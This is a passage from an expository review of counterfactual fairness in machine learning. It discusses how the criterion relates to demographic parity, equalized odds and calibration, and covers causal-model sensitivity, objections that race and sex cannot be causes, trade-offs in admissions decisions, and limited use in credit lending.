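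The main disagreement is about the second proof. In the test-score example, the predictor X + 10A satisfies parity under both equations, because its values are symmetric around 70 in each group. It is also counterfactually fair under X = U − 10A, but not under the reversed equation, where the first applicant's prediction is 80 but would have been 60 with A = 0. Rosenblatt and Witter can call the predictor's output "U", but this does not make it the variable that produced the test score. Their theorem holds if, as they say, they are free to choose the causal model, but a designer who wants to know whether a decision is fair to a real applicant does not have that freedom.

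Silva concludes that parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, such as a single background variable that acts the same way in both groups, and with limits on the form of the predictor. Without the limits on the predictor, a university could admit the top fifth of one group by U and the bottom fifth of the other, even if X = U − 10A is correct. This satisfies parity, but the university would have rejected almost everyone it admits had they belonged to the other group.

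Counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if the background variables and other inputs that A does not affect have the same distribution in both groups. When the formula for counterfactual fairness is averaged over everyone in group a, the left side becomes the rate at which the group receives a given prediction, and the right side becomes the rate at which the same people would receive it had they been in group a′. Under the condition above, that second rate equals the actual rate in group a′, so parity holds. The argument fails if, for example, the predictor uses a variable that precedes A and is associated with it.

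In practice, the procedure averages predictions over the likely values of U. If a test measures ability less reliably in one group, these averages will cluster more tightly in that group, and a high cut-off will select fewer of its members. Loftus and colleagues therefore claim the link to parity only where the records determine U.

Despite these qualifications, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still treats the two notions as equivalent and presents this as a weakness of counterfactual fairness.

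### The answer to the impossibility results

The impossibility proofs apply when base rates differ. Loftus and colleagues argue that if A is a cause of Y, that difference is itself a bias that a predictor should not reproduce. A perfect predictor of Y would satisfy both equalized odds and calibration, but it would also reproduce the whole effect of A. The predictor therefore does not need to aim for either criterion. It should instead predict as much of Y as possible from causes that A does not affect. *Counterfactual Fairness* says this makes the conflict between the criteria "irrelevant".

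This reinterprets the conflict but does not remove it. Suppose some customers avoid shops owned by members of one group, so that among equally skilled owners, 60% in that group repay their loans, compared with 80% in the other. A counterfactually fair predictor based on skill gives all these owners the same score, so its calibration differs by 20 percentage points between the groups. If the predictor also satisfies parity and is at all informative, the three-way conflict described earlier means it cannot satisfy equalized odds either.

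Silva acknowledges that the applicant may default and that a loan may leave them struggling with debt. Silva suggests that society should share the burden, for instance through public or charitable funds or tax incentives for banks. Without such support, a lender still has to bear the losses or pass them on.

Loftus and colleagues also claim that if A and Y are causally unconnected, a counterfactually fair predictor that uses only variables unaffected by A satisfies both equalized odds and calibration. This claim is false as stated. It is also stronger than the impossibility proofs' exception for equal base rates, which makes it possible for a predictor to meet both criteria but does not guarantee that it will.

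Suppose A is religion, and the region where people grew up influences their religion. Whether someone would repay a loan depends only on their savings, which are unrelated to region or religion, and half of each religious group would repay. A lender approves everyone who has enough savings to repay, plus everyone from the north, where 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 grew up. Changing someone's religion would not change where they grew up or what they saved, so the rule is counterfactually fair. Yet among people who would not repay, the lender approves 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, which violates equalized odds. Among those approved, 56% of group 1 and 83% of group 0 repay, which violates calibration.

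It is a bad rule, since region has nothing to do with repayment here. But region could enter a more sensible predictor by accident, for example if the lender's measure of savings partly reflected regional house prices. The claim holds if the predictor's inputs and the outcome are jointly independent of A, but being unaffected by A is not enough.

The four researchers knew that their definition permits causes of A as inputs. They advise anyone who finds this unfair to add the cause to the list of protected attributes, for example by listing a mother's race as well as the person's own. Silva stresses that this is a value judgement and not a requirement of the definition.

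Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, offer a more positive link to the statistical criteria. They show that the criterion equivalent to counterfactual fairness depends on how the bias entered the data:

- **Demographic parity**, if race affects whether the authorities record a crime but not whether a person commits it.
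- **Equalized odds**, if both group membership and the outcome affect who enters the data. For instance, wealthier people and people with a disease may both be more likely to have a laboratory test.
- **Calibration**, if group membership and the predictor's inputs affect who enters the data, as when people choose a bank partly because of their finances.

In an experiment on income data with a simulated protected attribute, the gap between groups was at most 0.004 on the matching criterion and between 0.08 and 0.82 on the others. The result would let an auditor choose a statistical test on causal grounds. But Anthis and Veitch assume that, once A is known, X is informative about the outcome only through the part of X that A does not affect. They also assume faithfulness, which excludes the reversed test-score equation, where A changes almost everyone's prediction but leaves the overall distribution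 of predictions the same.

### Allowing some routes and forbidding others

The version of counterfactual fairness discussed so far forbids every effect of A on the prediction. Berkeley's admissions would fail this criterion. Bhadane and colleagues proved that, in their model of the admissions, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity even if department choice and admission have a hidden common cause. Demographic parity requires equal overall admission rates, and Berkeley's were clearly unequal.

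Anyone who regards the choice of department as free will find this verdict too harsh. Path-specific fairness allows A to influence the prediction along some routes and forbids it along others. If X is the department, the requirement becomes

P(Ŷ(a′, x, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a, x, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The applicant's sex changes, but the department stays at x. If there are no hidden common causes, the corresponding test on data is whether each department admits men and women at equal rates. The original Berkeley analysis made this comparison.

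Separating the routes can also reveal effects that cancel out. Silva discusses an example by Plečko and Bareinboim in which membership of a group (A) lowers performance (X = U − A) but raises pay for a given performance, so average pay is X + A. The total effect of A on pay is zero, although the employer pays one group more for the same work. Silva replies that counterfactual fairness is a rule for building predictors, not for auditing existing salaries. A designer who accepts the route through performance can base predictions on X and leave out A.

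Loftus and colleagues extend the Berkeley example to a case where the allowed and forbidden routes meet. Let X₂ be the department and X₁ an applicant's funding, which depends on both sex and department. They allow sex to affect funding through the choice of department, but not directly. The prediction in the counterfactual world is then

Ŷ(a′, X₁(a′, X₂(a)), X₂(a))

in which the department keeps the value it had under the applicant's actual sex, a, while the direct effect on funding uses a′.

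As an invented example, let funding in thousands of dollars be X₁ = U₁ + 5X₂ − 2A, where A = 1 for women and X₂ = 1 for a well-funded department. A woman in a poorly funded department receives 6, so her U₁ is 8. A man with the same U₁ in the same department would receive 8. A path-specifically fair predictor can use that 8 and her department, which removes the direct penalty of 2 but keeps the effect of her choice of department. Suppose she would have chosen the well-funded department if she were a man. Someone who blames gender norms for the different choice would also forbid the path through department, and would compare her 6 with the 13 she would have received as a man.

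## Objections to explicit causal models, and the replies

### Assumptions that data cannot test

In the funding example, no data could fully confirm the equations used to calculate that the woman would have received 13 as a man. The statistician Philip Dawid has called such assumptions metaphysical, because no experiment could refute some of their implications. Loftus and colleagues concede the point, but prefer assumptions that others can see and dispute. Silva points out that the 2017 paper already described such models as provisional, to be revised if, for example, researchers later measured a hidden variable.

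In *Position*, which calls for a more pragmatic attitude to causal models, Loftus (2024) counts it as an advantage that these models can be refuted. If an experiment changes X and Y does not respond, the result refutes the graph X → Y but not a model that merely predicts Y from X. This is a good defence of the arrows in a causal graph, but it does not extend to the equations behind an individual's counterfactual. For example, no experiment could decide between the two test-score equations.

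Several researchers have therefore tried to use doubtful models without relying on any single one. In *When Worlds Collide* (2017), Russell, Kusner, Loftus and Silva looked for predictors that are approximately counterfactually fair under each of several competing models. Requiring exact fairness under all of them can be too restrictive. Under the two test-score equations, a disadvantaged applicant who scored 70 would have scored either 80 or 60 in the other group, so a predictor that is fair under both must treat scores of 60 and 80 in that group alike. The same applies to any two scores equally far from 70. A predictor that never falls as scores rise can do this only by giving everyone the same prediction. Silva now calls the 2017 paper an "early but primitive" attempt.

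Álvarez (2026) argues in *Implementing Causal Perception* that rival causal models should not be merged, because each represents a worldview and the disagreement between them is worth measuring. In an illustration with the German Credit dataset, which covers 1,000 loan applicants, two models that differed in one arrow led to different decisions for 21.7% of applicants. The gap in approval rates between groups was 59 percentage points under one model and 17 under the other. However, a bank that has measured this disagreement must still give each applicant a single answer.

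A list of rival models also helps only if somebody has thought of the right one. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, start from one model and calculate how badly hidden common causes could upset it. Their main example uses the law school data. Race affects college grades and exam scores, grades also affect exam scores, and the background variables behind the two are independent. But something unrecorded, such as family wealth, might influence both. The method has four steps:

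1. Build a counterfactually fair predictor from the original model.
2. Set a limit on how strongly the background variables may be correlated.
3. Within that limit, find the correlation that would make the predictor most unfair, meaning that a change of race would alter its predictions most.
4. Repeat with other limits.

An auditor can also find the weakest correlation that would produce an unacceptable level of unfairness, then ask experts whether a hidden cause of that strength is plausible. Statisticians have used similar reasoning since Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. In the experiments by Kilbertus and colleagues, counterfactually fair predictors were still fairer than ordinary ones when the hidden causes were strong. But the method assumes that each equation adds a background variable to the effects of the recorded causes. This excludes the reversed test-score equation,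 so the method covers only some of the ways a model might be wrong.

Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, replace the single estimate with a range. Their algorithm generates many causal models that could have produced the data, calculates the effect of changing the protected attribute in each, and reports an interval that contains 95% of the results. They applied it to COMPAS, counting scores above 5 as high. For women with at most two prior offences and a misdemeanour charge, being a man would have raised the chance of a high score by between 8 and 47 percentage points. For similar women with a felony charge, the interval ran from −6 to 31, so the effect could be in either direction.

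The interval for race was much narrower, from 23 to 28 points, but it measures a "spurious effect", an association due to hidden common causes, rather than an effect of race. Rho and colleagues' graph has no path of arrows from race to the score, not even through a defendant's prior record. The effect of changing a defendant's race is therefore zero by assumption, and COMPAS satisfies counterfactual fairness. Since race has no effect on the score in this model, the spurious effect is just the observed gap of 25 points with a margin for error. Yet in the paper's own introductory example, race does affect prior records, because a biased judge may treat the same conduct more strictly. The intervals allow for unknown equations and hidden variables, but they depend on the graph being correct.

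Software can propose a graph, but the result depends on the software. Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, ran three standard procedures on the UCI Adult dataset, which records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year:

- **PC** found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths, for instance through marital status and working hours.
- **GES** found a direct arrow from sex to income but no path from race.
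- **FCI** found only one path whose direction it could fully determine, from marital status to income.

No path from a protected attribute to income appeared in all three graphs. Some disagreement is expected, because FCI, unlike the other two methods, allows for hidden common causes and so leaves more arrows undecided. Zanna and colleagues do not claim that the three graphs are equally credible. *Counterfactual Fairness* also asked designers to use their knowledge of the subject, which can rule out some graphs that the data allow.

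Zanna and colleagues propose attaching a "Causal Card" to any fairness claim that rests on a causal model. Its six fields cover the claim and its context, the model or models considered, the important assumptions and omissions, whether the finding holds under plausible alternatives, how well supported the claim is, and what the institution will do about it. This is close to what Loftus and colleagues asked for in 2018, but it adds that a poorly supported claim should carry less weight in decisions. It also makes "unresolved" an acceptable verdict, which would suit the Berkeley admissions data. Nobody has yet tested whether the cards change how institutions behave, and Zanna and colleagues offer no general rule for deciding which alternatives are plausible enough to include.

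### Whether race and sex can be causes

All of these methods treat race or sex as something that could change while a person's background variables stay the same. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu reject this idea. Their paper *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category, just as being unmarried is part of being a bachelor and not an effect of it. Expectations about which subjects suit women might be an example. If so, a causal model with an arrow from sex to choice of department wrongly treats part of what sex is as one of its effects.

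A causal model also assumes that we can change one arrow without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that if we removed the social facts from sex, the variable would no longer mean what sex means in our society. It would also be hard to explain why sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong, since those social facts make it one.

An older objection is that nobody can assign people a race in an experiment, so it is unclear what "changing someone's race" means. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) note in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that researchers can sometimes get around this by changing how a decision-maker *perceives* race, for instance by changing the name on a job application. This can show how an employer responds to a name, but not how race affected the applicant's education and test scores, which counterfactual fairness also concerns.

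One version of the objection holds that no meaningful aspect of race can be a cause, because race has many aspects and no single intervention controls them all. Silva dismisses this argument as an "old favorite zombie". Its conclusion does not follow, since an employer's reaction to a name can cause a rejection even if race as a whole causes nothing. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection does not depend on that inference. They claim that the relation between race or sex and some of its supposed effects is not causal.

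Loftus suggests checking whether an objection to a causal model would apply equally to a predictive model with the same variables. A doubt about whether the "race" column in a dataset properly measures race would apply to both. It would also undermine demographic parity and equalized odds, so it is no reason to prefer those criteria. However, Loftus cites Kohler-Hausmann and Hu among those who object that race cannot be manipulated, and accepts that this is a reasonable objection to causal models in particular, so the check does not answer it.

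Loftus replies that causal models can adapt, as in later work with Lucius Bynum and Julia Stoyanovich. Their *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) looks for policies that would shrink an existing disparity, and intervenes on things a policymaker can change instead of on race. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) holds a person's race fixed and looks for different starting conditions that would explain a different outcome for them. Both approaches avoid the disputed counterfactual of what would have happened to this person had their race been different. But counterfactual fairness is defined by that counterfactual, so avoiding it concedes a good deal to the critics.

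### Harm to the people the criteria should help

Even with a correct causal model, a causal criterion might lead to bad decisions. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a college that can admit only a limited share of its applicants. It knows each applicant's race and test score, and it wants both more graduates and a more diverse class. They proved that if its admissions policy has to satisfy any of the common causal criteria, there is almost always another policy that would produce both more graduates and more diversity, so everyone with these aims would prefer it, however they weigh one against the other. ("Almost always" is meant in a technical sense. Exceptions exist, but they are negligible in roughly the way that fractions are negligible among all real numbers.)

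The result covers criteria that limit the effect of race on decisions, such as counterfactual fairness and its path-specific versions. It also covers causal versions of the statistical criteria. One requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and separately among those who would not.

Nilforoshan and colleagues also proved that one prominent criterion requires the college to give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their score. A short argument shows how counterfactual fairness can have this effect. Suppose race affects scores partly at random, so that anyone might have had any score as a member of the other group. Counterfactual fairness then requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average of the chances attached to the scores they might have had in the other group. For the applicant with the highest chance,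 the average can be that high only if everyone in the other group has the same chance. By the same reasoning, everyone in the applicant's own group must have that chance too.

This argument depends on the disadvantage being random. If it lowers every affected applicant's score by exactly ten points, the college can add the ten points back and rank applicants as before. If it is random, the lottery result is also a problem for the procedure described earlier, which averages predictions over the likely values of U. That average depends only on the applicant's records, so unless it is the same for everyone, it is not strictly counterfactually fair under these conditions. The procedure's designers could reply that the average estimates a fair prediction.

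An invented example shows how a lottery can produce fewer graduates and admit fewer students from a minority group than selection that uses scores. A college has 500 places for 800 applicants from group 0 and 200 from group 1. In each group, half have high scores and an 80% chance of graduating, and half have low scores and a 40% chance. A lottery admits about 400 people from group 0 and 100 from group 1, of whom 300 graduate. The college could instead admit 380 high scorers from group 0, along with all 100 high scorers and 20 low scorers from group 1. It would then have 392 graduates and admit 20 more students from group 1 than the lottery does.

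Silva's 2024 note does not mention this theorem, but it contains a possible reply. Counterfactual fairness constrains a *prediction* by filtering the information that may go into it, and a *decision* can then take other aims into account, such as a minimum intake of students from a certain background. Silva writes that anyone who expects the criterion to solve problems of resource allocation or Pareto optimality by itself has "seriously misunderstood it". For decisions, Silva points to other methods, including one that the same four researchers published in 2019. Silva admits that the abstract of the 2017 paper used "prediction" and "decision" loosely, and Nilforoshan and colleagues state that they study only decisions.

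The distinction answers the theorem as a formal objection to counterfactually fair predictors, because the theorem assumes that the policy itself meets the criterion. It is less reassuring in practice. If a college admits the applicants with the highest predictions, the constraint on the prediction largely determines the decision. If the college adjusts the ranking to meet other aims, the final decisions, which are what applicants care about, may no longer be counterfactually fair. Constraining the prediction may also discard information that would have helped the college choose students who would graduate.

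A defender of the criterion can also reply that the theorem ranks policies by their results, and that the people who would all prefer the alternative policy are those who care about graduation and diversity. Someone who thinks each applicant has a right to a decision unaffected by race need not accept that more graduates make up for violating that right.

### Little use in practice

Another objection is that hardly anyone uses the method. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) reports that a review of 414 articles found no study applying counterfactual fairness to real credit data. That review, *Towards Fair AI* (de Castro Vieira, Barboza and colleagues, 2025), supports a narrower claim. The reviewers' search found 414 articles, but they read 50 in full and analysed 34. None of the 34 put counterfactual fairness into practice, while 16 used demographic parity and eight used equalized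 odds.

De Castro Vieira and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard it is to specify a full causal graph for credit data, but they did not test that interpretation. The finding also does not hold for the whole literature, since Rosenblatt and Witter's comparison of causal and simpler methods included credit data. The review covers published research, not what lenders do. Over 60% of its empirical studies relied on the German Credit dataset, so even the statistical criteria have had little testing on current loans.

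Rajamanickam, who works at a credit union, applied a different causal method to 89,465 mortgage applications made in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. The study divides the gap, which its model puts at 7.9 percentage points, into two parts:

- **Direct:** the difference in denial rates that would remain if both groups had the financial profiles of white applicants from similar neighbourhoods. This was 1.9 points, or 23% of the gap, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 3.6.
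- **Indirect:** the amount by which the denial rate for Black applicants would fall if they had those profiles instead of their own. This was 6.1 points, or 77%.

The study audits past decisions, whether or not an algorithm made them, and does not build a fair predictor. If its estimates are right, removing direct discrimination would leave about three-quarters of the gap.

There are two reasons to doubt the estimates. The data contain no credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for approved loans and from the lender's stated reasons for denied ones. The inferred score depends on the decision it is supposed to help explain, which could make finances look more important than they were. Rajamanickam also claims that the method works even if hidden factors affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision, but the proof does not establish this. The proof assumes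 that the denial rate among people with certain finances equals the rate that would result from *giving* people those finances. A hidden common cause can make the two rates differ, the same problem that left the Berkeley data inconclusive.

Loftus's position paper suggests why researchers have been slow to adopt causal methods in general. A causal model makes more assumptions than a predictive one, which gives referees more to criticise and later researchers more to refute. Cautious authors therefore choose predictive models, then often discuss the results as if they were causal. Loftus argues that this double standard is usually wrong, because the extra assumptions let a causal model answer questions that a predictive model cannot.

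The paper presents this argument as relatively uncontroversial, but its evidence is mainly about how authors write. For example, it cites a survey of 1,170 articles in medical and public health journals. Few of the articles stated an aim to estimate causal effects, but 60% of discussion sections recommended some action. This supports the claim that researchers want causal conclusions, but it does not show that referees treat causal models more harshly.

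Loftus labels other parts of the explanation speculative and cites no evidence for them. One is that researchers who prefer predictive models are often avoiding responsibility for their conclusions. Another is that computer science favours automatic, scalable methods that need few assumptions, whereas a causal model needs fresh judgement for each problem. A third is that referees at highly competitive machine learning conferences look for reasons to reject papers and find them in causal assumptions.

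Lenders may have a practical reason to avoid counterfactual fairness. It usually requires each applicant's race as an input, and the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from treating applicants differently because of race.
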